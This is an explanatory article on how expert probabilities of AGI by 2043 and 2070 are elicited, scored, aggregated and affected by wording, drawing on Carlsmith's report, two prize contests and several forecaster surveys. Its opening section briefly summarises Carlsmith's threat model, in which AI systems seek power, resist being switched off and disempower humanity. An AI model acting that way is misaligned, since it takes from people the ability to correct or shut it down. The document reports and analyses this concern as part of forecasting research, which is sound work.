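# Probabilities of AGI by 2043 or 2070: how experts' estimates are obtained, interpreted and revised

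## Why are experts asked about AGI by 2043 and by 2070?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at about human cost or less. Researchers, forecasters and funders disagree about when it will arrive, and since the early 2020s they have often stated their views as the probability that AGI will exist by a fixed date. Two dates recur, 2043 and 2070, though neither marks an event that anyone expects in that particular year. The 2070 date comes from a report that a researcher at a grantmaking foundation published in 2021, and the 2043 date comes from a prize contest that a different foundation announced about a year and a half later.

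### Credences, odds and curves

The answer to a deadline question is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It isn't based on a frequency, since AGI can arrive for the first time only once. A credence can also be expressed as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a credence of 50% is odds of 1.

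A forecaster who estimates the probability of AGI by each year produces a curve that statisticians call a cumulative distribution. Suppose the curve is at 25% in 2043 and 50% in 2070. The forecaster then sees a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2043, a 25% chance that it arrives between the two dates, and a 50% chance that it arrives after 2070 or never. If AGI has not arrived by 2043 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the chance that it arrives by 2070 is 25% divided by the remaining 75%, or one in three.

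The cumulative probability of AGI can't fall over time, because AGI that has arrived by 2043 has also arrived by 2070. It also may not reach 100%, since AGI may never arrive. Within those limits it can rise at any rate, so two people who give the same probability for 2043 can give very different ones for 2070.

### 2070: a date within a lifetime

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses 2070 as the deadline in a six-premise argument that AI systems might seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. The first premise, the only one about timing, is that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. He gave that premise a 65% probability.

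An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. This model represents, about as well as a person could, the effects of gaining or losing power, such as what would happen if the system had more computers or tried to stop people from switching it off. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, could plan but didn't meet this last condition, because its model covered only the Go board.

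He chose 2070 to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He added that the main arguments do not depend on the systems arriving within any particular period.

Carlsmith's 65% is his probability that it will be feasible to build APS systems by 2070, though people sometimes quote it as a forecast of AGI. APS systems can be less capable than AGI. A system that surpassed the best scientists and hackers but could not do most other jobs might qualify, and Carlsmith wrote that he was deliberately erring towards including weaker systems. AGI "by 2070" also normally means that somebody has built it, not just that it is feasible. (Whether people would have strong incentives to build APS systems is his second premise.) However, a machine that did all human work without plans or strategic awareness would be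 AGI but not an APS system. On balance, the 65% is probably higher than the same person's probability of AGI by 2070.

He also did not present it as the product of long study. He spent little space on the question and relied partly on colleagues' investigations, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but he thought anything below about 10% was "weirdly confident". The figure mattered to the report mainly as the first of six probabilities, one for each premise, that he multiplied together. His estimate for all six premises together was about 5%, which he had raised to more than 10% by May 2022.

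### 2043: the Future Fund's prize

On September 23, 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the fund, explained that AI was one of its top funding priorities, but that this choice rested on difficult judgments he thought outsiders had not scrutinized enough. If those judgments were wrong, the fund wanted to know quickly, because it would then redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. It also wanted to find out whether large prizes are a good way to buy knowledge.

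To make the challenge definite he published his own probabilities, together with the values to which an entrant would have to move them.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Moved to this, $500,000 | Moved to this, $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| If AGI comes by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential through loss of control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

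The year 2043 comes from a round horizon of 20 years. Beckstead described the 20% as the chance of AGI "in the next 20 years", and the contest was to close on December 23, 2022, nine days before that period would begin. If the fund had launched its prize in 2025, the standard date would presumably be 2046.

He called the 20% a blend of several intuitive models, and said that he and the fund meant such figures as fair betting odds rather than statistical results. He was confident that computers would eventually do what brains do. A simple statistical starting point, chosen before looking at the technology in detail, already gave AGI a fair chance within two decades. The version he liked best, by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, put 8% on AGI by 2036. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades but was less sure about later ones, so he gave the nearer decades somewhat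 more weight. Progress in deep learning had impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but not enough to move his estimate far from what the other considerations suggested. He warned that his figures did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team.

The third row of the table gives a 15% probability of catastrophe if AGI comes by 2070. People can agree on this figure and still disagree about how likely AGI is by then. If two people accept the 15%, but one gives AGI by 2070 a probability of 5% and the other gives it 90%, then the first gives AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe a probability of less than 1%, and the second gives it 13.5%. The year 2070 probably came from Carlsmith, whose analysis Beckstead cited as the closest to his own view of the risk.

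Beckstead stated no probability of AGI by 2070, but it must lie between his figures of 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, because a cumulative probability cannot fall over time. His description of the distribution allows a closer estimate. He wrote that the probability per year declined roughly in a straight line, with about twice as much weight at the start as at the end of the century, and that a long tail followed. If the line runs from 2023 to 2100 and the probabilities over that period add up to 60%, it must start at about 1.04 percentage points a year and end at about 0.52. This gives 19% by 2043, close to the 20% he stated, and about 41% by 2070. The 2070 figure is a reconstruction based on a shape he called rough.

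The fund deliberately asked for large shifts in probability, which Beckstead argued would have clearer consequences for its grants and be easier to recognize. One commenter on the announcement objected that paying in proportion to the shift would be fairer than using thresholds, since two essays might each move the judges halfway to a threshold, and an author who knew of evidence on both sides had a reason to present only one. Another replied that a shift a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to a decision-maker as one that reaches it, because a small shift changes few decisions and improves each of them only slightly. The rules did allow the fund to split a prize among entries that jointly reached a threshold, and to pay something for intermediate shifts. Even if no probability moved, the fund planned to pay $50,000 each for the three most informative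 analyses and $15,000 each for at least three more, though it might award fewer of these if entrants won some of the larger prizes.

The contest ended too soon to test any of this. The fund's staff resigned in an open letter on November 10 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The next day, FTX filed for bankruptcy and its founder stepped down as chief executive (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the top of the announcement warning entrants that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

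### Open Philanthropy's contest

Many people had already put weeks into their entries. Eleven days after the resignations Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised that Open Philanthropy would run a contest of its own, with the same purpose, less money and different judges. The rules followed on March 10, 2023. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked entrants to address one of two questions:

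1. What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?
2. If AGI is developed by 2070, how likely is it that people lose control over an AGI system and that an existential catastrophe follows?

Open Philanthropy's contest kept both of the Future Fund's dates, with 2070 still used as a condition, but dropped the question about 2100. It also changed the definition of AGI. The Future Fund had counted any AI that transformed the world as deeply as cheap substitutes for all human labor would, whereas Open Philanthropy meant AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks.

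Open Philanthropy dropped the thresholds. An anonymous panel of employees from its global health and longtermist teams would judge the essays. Two thirds of the weight went to how far an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. An essay could therefore win without changing any judge's central estimate, for instance by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution or by identifying worthwhile further research. After a first round to remove entries not made in good faith, the judges would pick at least 24 finalists, then choose six winners from among them to share $225,000.

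The judges' own credences for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, even though they were colleagues at one foundation with the same in-house research to draw on. Those happen to be the two values to which the Future Fund's earlier contest had asked entrants to move Beckstead's credence for a $500,000 prize.

Two days after the launch, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the judging panel in a comment on Schukraft and Favaloro's post. He wrote that Open Philanthropy holds strong and unusual views about the future of AI, and that a wider set of judges would give the contest more credibility. He later said that a foundation offering a prize on a scientific topic ordinarily puts one or two of its own people on the panel and fills the other seats with established experts. He argued that self-selected groups of like-minded people are especially prone to confirm what they already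 believe, and that a contest with in-house judges would probably do the same.

Jason Schukraft replied the next day, conceding that he too worried about groupthink, expected most entries to come from people who already shared the staff's outlook, and saw a risk that the judges would miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. The foundation had considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted to change its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. He said he was also working on a separate project that engaged directly with people who disagreed about AI risk. Another commenter defended the decision more bluntly, arguing that the foundation learns nothing if an essay wins over an outside judge with arguments that don't persuade the foundation.

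In reply, Thorstad distinguished arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling from arguments that are compelling. In-house judges can identify the first kind, so Schukraft's defense holds if the aim is only to inform a funder's decisions. But they are much less useful for checking whether the funder is right, because the people whose beliefs are in question also decide what counts as a good reason to give them up.

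The Future Fund had partly addressed this worry. It also judged its own contest, but arranged for a panel of superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy on past, mostly short-term, forecasting questions) to review some of the entries independently and recommend extra prizes for any that the fund had wrongly passed over. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would admit that it was a mistake. Open Philanthropy's rules did not provide for a second panel of this kind.

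Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 submissions. Only one of the six winning essays is mainly about when AGI will arrive. In it, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow use evidence from financial markets to argue that investors do not expect AGI within 30 years. Their essay shared first prize with Quintin Pope's, on whether human evolution is evidence for a sudden and dangerous jump in AI abilities. The other four, by David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates, deal mainly with the risk of catastrophe. Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

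He also announced a $75,000 award, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held from June to October 2022. He called its results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The tournament's organizers had asked superforecasters for the unconditional probability of AGI by 2070, which neither contest had asked for, using nearly the same definition of AGI as the Future Fund. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their answer as 13%, lower than the 20% Beckstead had given for AGI by 2043.

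## How are the probabilities obtained and combined?

Beckstead reached his 20% by weighing arguments himself. Most other published probabilities of AGI combine the answers of many people. Organizers have collected these answers in three main ways: a one-off survey of thousands of researchers, a smaller panel that takes a new survey every month, and a group of forecasters who first write reviews alone and then argue with each other. The organizers also have to decide what to reward people for and how to combine the answers into one number. The method of combining them can by itself move the result by several percentage points.

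### A mass survey

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. They gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and in October 2023 invited them to take a survey on "the future of AI progress". They kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract mainly people with strong views. In a pilot, they offered one group $50 and another group nothing. The group offered money responded much more often, so they extended the offer to everyone. 2,778 people took part, 15% of those whose addresses worked.

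The survey took about 16 minutes, and each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions. The one closest to AGI concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team turned 1,714 people's answers to it into one forecast in three steps:

1. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half answered a fixed-probabilities question: in how many years would the chance of HLMI be 10%, 50% and 90%? The others answered a fixed-years question: how likely was HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years?
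2. The team fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points.
3. For every year, the team took the mean of all the individual curves.

A gamma curve is a cumulative distribution for a waiting time. It rises from zero towards 100% and has two adjustable parameters, shape and scale. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40. A gamma curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 7.5 years passes within a percentage point of all three. The curve can then be used to estimate probabilities the respondent didn't give, such as 76% within 30 years.

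The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass exactly through three points. It also always ends at 100%, so if a respondent sees a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive, the fit has to represent that doubt as a very long wait. These limitations matter more for 2070 than for 2043. Half of the respondents gave a probability for 2043 directly, because it is twenty years after the survey. Their forty-year estimates reach only 2063, so their values for 2070 are extrapolated.

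Before fitting any curves, the team threw out answers in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. About 200 people gave such answers across all the questions about dates. Some of them also gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, apparently because they took "within 10 years" and "within 20 years" as mutually exclusive, when the second includes the first. The team kept answers of "never" and treated them as a wait of 100 million years.

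The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so its value for 2043 must be somewhat below 50%. A typical respondent may have given different years. For example, the average for 2027 would also be 10% if one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by then and the rest thought it impossible. The curve also combines answers to the two question formats, which produce systematically different dates.

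Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents to check whether the 15% who answered were unusual. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The team took this as a sign that the survey had not mainly drawn people with an ideological stake in the question. It also means that nearly all of the curves came from people who had not studied the question closely, and they had only a few minutes to answer it.

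### A monthly panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has far fewer members and requires much more work from each. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey members monthly for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on them, while the median superforecaster spent 90.

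The institute drew up its own list of people to invite, so it can compare those who joined with those who did not. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, made up 14% of the list but 28% of the respondents. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the list but 8% of the respondents. The institute therefore weights the answers to bring these shares close to those on the list. The weighting hardly changes the main results, which suggests that the uneven response did not produce them.

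For most quantities, each member gives three values, which they think the truth has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The institute reports the median of the members' middle values. It also fits a curve to each member's three values, and estimates from these curves that about half of the total spread comes from members' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. Members also write down their reasons, and the best explanations win prizes. In the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words. Readers can use these explanations to tell whether two people who both answered 30% meant the same thing. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons because members had read it in opposite ways.

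The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panel members gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute scores forecasts against official data where they exist, but no official body records the arrival of AGI, so the panel itself will decide. AGI here meant a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming that a majority does agree before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

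This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%, because the 50% chance that it comes by then if it happens at all must be multiplied by the 80% chance that it happens. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and interpolating linearly between the 2039 and 2050 figures gives about 27% by 2043. These results are rough because the product of two medians may not equal the median of the products.

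An earlier question had a different problem. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match at that time. It first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

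Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The panelist should then expect it to get 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, of the votes, rather than 20%. The institute corrected its wording. In its 2026 question about AGI, it avoids the problem by asking how likely it is that a majority will agree. The same panelist would answer 20%. But the answer is still a forecast of expert opinion, which could lag behind the technology or run ahead of it. The question also covers the years up to 2100, while the institute has committed to only three years of surveys.

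Other forecasting questions are settled by fewer judges. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. A question for the monthly panel asks whether AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of seven famous mathematical problems, with five expert mathematicians judging whether the help was substantial. The superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* said that this made the wording somewhat clearer, though it was still highly subjective.

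### Reviews first, then discussion

Good Judgment Inc. maintains a list of superforecasters and sells their services. Open Philanthropy gave it a $231,000 contract to have some of them review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and forecast when AGI would arrive. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without, gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises, though one forecaster skipped a premise. They worked alone and wrote up their reasoning, which 17 agreed to publish.

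Good Judgment then posted all the questions on a platform where the reviewers could work as a team, challenge each other and change their figures. More superforecasters joined at this point. The company reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. The medians for AGI were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

People who write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's can't copy a confident colleague, so their errors are more likely to differ and cancel out. Discussion then spreads facts that only one or two of them knew, though it can also spread mistakes. It is impossible to say how much discussion changed the estimates in this case. The median for Carlsmith's first premise, about timing, rose from 67.5% among the original 21 to 80% in the final round, but new people had joined and eight months had passed, during which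 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Rewards for accuracy

Grace and colleagues paid their respondents $50 whatever they answered. Forecasters on the monthly panel can also win prizes for accuracy, which the institute calculates with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they state what they believe. The standard one for probabilities is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

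Take a forecaster whose credence in AGI by 2043 is 20%. By stating 20%, the forecaster can expect a score of

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16.

If a forecaster's true credence is 20%, stating either 40% or 0% raises the expected penalty to 0.20. In general, misstating a credence increases the expected penalty by the square of the distance between the stated and true credences. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the forecaster would do better by stating 0%, with an expected penalty of 0.20, than by honestly stating 20%, with an expected penalty of 0.32.

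A proper scoring rule still gives forecasters little incentive when the outcome won't be known until 2043. Suppose an organizer pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% but states 40% then loses $40 on average. At 5% interest, $40 paid in January 2043 is worth about $18 at the end of 2026, and $40 paid in January 2070 is worth about $5. Hardly anyone will do an extra day's research for that. The organizer may also no longer exist when the payment is due. The Future Fund, for example, collapsed within two months of announcing its prizes.

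The arrival of AGI could also change what money is worth to the winner, either because everyone has become rich or because something has gone badly wrong. If our forecaster expects a dollar to be worth half as much in a world with AGI, a scoring rule that is proper in dollars would reward understating the probability. The best figure to state would be (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11%, instead of 20%.

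Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. A cautious forecast rarely wins first place, even when it reflects what the forecaster believes.

### Rewards for predicting other forecasters

An organizer who doesn't want to wait until 2043 can, for example, reward accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, in the hope that people who do well on these are also better at distant ones. The monthly panel mixes near and far deadlines partly to test this.

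Another possibility is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the closer their answers are to those of other forecasters, such as the median of a second group working on the same question. Forecasters who believe the second group is careful, honest and equally well informed will expect it to reach the same conclusion they do, so their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate. The organizer can pay as soon as both groups have finished.

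The argument fails for anyone who thinks that the others are wrong. A forecaster with a credence of 60% who expects the second group to settle on 15% will earn most by answering 15%. If many dissenters do this, the organizer will see agreement that doesn't exist. Forecasters may also choose a well-known figure, such as Beckstead's 20%, merely because everyone has seen it. An employee of an AI company who knows about unreleased results would have a reason to ignore them, since the other group can't take them into account. All of these errors push answers toward conventional opinion about AGI, which many people who commission forecasts want to test.

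Ezra Karger, one of the panel's organizers, has defended asking people about their colleagues' views, arguing that someone who would call AI progress rapid whatever happened can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. Murphy and colleagues list reciprocal scoring as one method the panel might adopt, but none of the questions in the first three surveys used it.

### Combining several forecasts

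Suppose three people give AGI by 2043 probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. Their mean is 33% and their median is 20%. A third method converts the probabilities to odds (0.11, 0.25 and 2.33) and takes the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. This gives odds of 0.40, or a probability of 29%. The differences between the methods are clearer when one forecaster takes a more extreme view.

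| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 33% | 20% | 29% |
| 10%, 20%, 95% | 42% | 20% | 45% |
| 1%, 20%, 70% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

The median stays at 20% throughout. This protects it against cranks and typing errors, and Murphy and colleagues cite a body of research in which a simple median performs quite well across many subjects. The drawback is that a group in which two thirds say 20% and one third says 70% has the same median as a group in which everyone says 20%.

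The arithmetic mean is the right answer if one of the three forecasters is correct and nobody knows which. It barely changes when the lowest forecast drops from 10% to 1%, whereas the geometric mean of odds falls by about half, and would fall to zero if any forecast were 0%. This sensitivity is a defect if people write "1%" when they mean "unlikely", but it is reasonable if they mean 1% literally, because going from 10% to 1% takes as much evidence as going from 50% to 8%.

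The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence neatly: if something doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds double too. The mean doesn't behave this way. Doubling the three odds in the example raises the mean from 33% to 45%, and its odds grow by a factor of only 1.6. Averages of probabilities also tend to be too cautious when people hold different pieces of evidence. If ten people each have separate grounds for saying 80%, together they have grounds for saying more than 80%. Murphy and colleagues cite a related mathematical result, that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.)

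In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record on mostly short-term questions, estimated the probability of AGI within 20 years at the FTX Foundation's request, under roughly the definition that the Future Fund used for its prize. Eleven members gave figures between 10% and 70%. The group dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds for the other nine, which gave 32%. Beckstead's figure for nearly the same date was 20%.

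Dropping the lowest and highest forecasts, 10% and 70%, made almost no difference. Including them still gives 32%, because they are about equally far from it when measured in odds. The choice of forecasters mattered more, as a separate calculation for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined gave 26%.

In January 2023 the group published eight individual forecasts, this time for an AI that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 44% to 75%. Their mean and geometric mean of odds were both 63%, and their median was 65%. Good Judgment's 21 reviewers disagreed much more about whether APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Fourteen gave 60% or more, and the other seven gave 35% or less. Their median was 67.5%, but their mean was 59% and their geometric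 mean of odds 60%. The median was one of the 14 higher estimates, so it would have been the same if the other seven reviewers had all answered 1%.

### Protocols from other fields

Engineers, ecologists and health economists also need experts' probabilities for things they can't yet observe, and they have developed stricter procedures for obtaining them. The 2023 survey, the monthly panel, Good Judgment and Samotsvety all produced their AGI dates without using any of the three best-known procedures in full. A smaller, little-noticed exercise may have used one.

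Good Judgment came closest to the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Under IDEA, a fixed group of experts make private estimates, discuss why they differ and then privately revise them. The organizer averages the revised estimates. If Good Judgment had kept its 21 reviewers separate from the newcomers and asked for their estimates again right after the discussion, it could have measured what the discussion changed.

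SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on a trained facilitator. The experts first write down their own probability distributions, then discuss them and agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. For AGI, this would produce a complete probability curve with a documented reason for its shape. The facilitator could also ask for the chance that AGI never arrives, which the gamma curves of the 2023 survey can't represent. But a group that has to agree may give in to its most forceful member.

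Roger Cooke's method, which grew out of risk analysis, weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, but the experts don't. They give ranges, and the analyst assigns more weight to people whose ranges are narrow but still contain the truth about as often as they should. Experts who do badly may get no weight at all. Suitable test questions are hard to find for AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. An analyst could use next year's AI test scores or investment figures, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to events decades away.

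Weighting by accuracy also changes the result only if accurate and inaccurate forecasters disagree. Murphy and colleagues looked for such disagreement among members of the public whose accuracy they knew from earlier studies. Correlations between accuracy and forecasts about AI were weak, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27. Less accurate forecasters expected faster progress in areas such as drug discovery and self-driving cars, while more accurate ones expected more investment in AI.

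## How much does the wording change the answer?

Rewording a question about AGI can move the pooled forecast by decades, while choosing a median instead of a mean can move it by several percentage points. The clearest evidence for the effect of wording comes from surveys whose organizers gave different versions of one question to randomly chosen groups. The groups differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

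### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 survey randomly split respondents between two wordings. Fixed-probabilities questions asked for the year by which HLMI had a given chance of arriving, and the answers put a 50% chance in 2040, 17 years away. Fixed-years questions asked how likely HLMI was by a given year, and the answers put a 50% chance in 2057, 34 years away. A person with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive would give consistent answers to both kinds of question, but the two groups' answers were inconsistent.

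Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys in the same series. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect among 289 machine learning researchers surveyed in late 2019. After adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, they estimated that fixed-probabilities questions shortened the predicted time until a 50% chance of HLMI by 57%, which would reduce 34 years to about 15. Researchers with first degrees from Asia seemed to expect HLMI much sooner than those with first degrees from North America, but when the team added question format to the analysis, only the format had a statistically significant effect.

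Sarma and colleagues put the usual size of such effects at ten to 15 years, a little below the 17-year gap between the two halves in 2023. That gap also exceeds the 13 years by which the combined HLMI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The movement was still real, because Grace and colleagues found it when they compared only people who had answered the fixed-probabilities version in each year, and a bias that is equally strong in both years cancels out when the years are compared.

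A deadline question is a fixed-years question with a single year, so the prize contests chose the format that tends to give later dates. Many older surveys instead gave experts probabilities and asked for the matching years. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016) asked experts only for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The median respondent named 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, which implies a probability of nearly 90% by 2070. Some of that confidence may come from the format, but we can't tell how much because nobody answered a fixed-years version.

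### Tasks or occupations

Grace and colleagues also asked about human-level AI in two ways. The HLMI question is about "every task". The other is about full automation of labor, which comes when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore work for which being human is inherently an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether it is adopted.

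The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. The dates should be closer, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complex task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one.

| Forecast in the 2023 survey | Year of 50% chance | Probability by 2043 | Probability by 2070 |
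|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 2040 | above 50% | above 50% |
| HLMI, fixed years | 2057 | below 50% | above 50% |
| HLMI, both formats | 2047 | below 50% | above 50% |
| Full automation of labor, both formats | 2116 | below 50% | below 50% |

A journalist could cite the same survey to claim that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people at all work by 2070, or that they don't.

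Sarma and colleagues say the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to think of feasibility, which excludes deployment, although some may have considered it anyway.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If the two phrases describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect. Respondents may instead see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. The questions also differed in that only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and only the labor question followed a series of questions about single occupations.

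The assumption about disruption can't account for much of the gap between the two forecasts. The HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it is at very roughly 30% in 2037, when the curve for full automation reaches 10%. If respondents regarded the two as the same event and thought a disruption would prevent it, they would need to see about a two-in-three chance of disruption by 2037 to lower their estimate from 30% to 10%.

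The preceding questions are a more likely explanation for the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates. Before respondents dated full automation, they had estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and dated that too. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace midwives before 2100 can't consistently say that they will replace everyone by 2050. Respondents to the HLMI question didn't have to think of the hardest case, and may have pictured something more like a very good office worker.

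If this is the cause, the later date could be the more carefully considered one. Some evidence supports the earlier date, though. The team also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But the extrapolation ignores any acceleration and covers only single areas of AI. In 2023, everyone who answered the full automation question had seen the occupations first, so a cleaner test would be to ask a random group that question without showing them the occupations beforehand.

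### Carlsmith's systems or AGI

The superforecasters Good Judgment recruited to review Carlsmith's report gave final median estimates for 2070 of 80% for the feasibility of APS systems and 40% for AGI, which look hard to reconcile.

The two figures are compatible because the definitions differ. But if AGI exists in at most 40% of futures and APS systems are feasible in 80%, then in at least 40% of futures people can build APS systems by 2070 and AGI still doesn't exist. That is at least half of the futures in which APS systems are feasible.

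The claim can also be expressed as a delay in years. Suppose the probability of APS systems rises in a straight line from zero in 2023 to 80% in 2070, passing 40% in about 2046. If AGI always followed APS systems after a fixed delay, that delay would have to be about 23 years for the probability of AGI to reach 40% only in 2070.

The definitions imply some delay between APS systems and AGI, because APS systems can lack many of the abilities that AGI needs, such as physical skills, and only have to be feasible to build. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records an argument from the 2022 tournament that returns may diminish, making the last stretch before advanced AI the hardest. A superforecaster who thinks this applies to robots could defend a delay of two decades.

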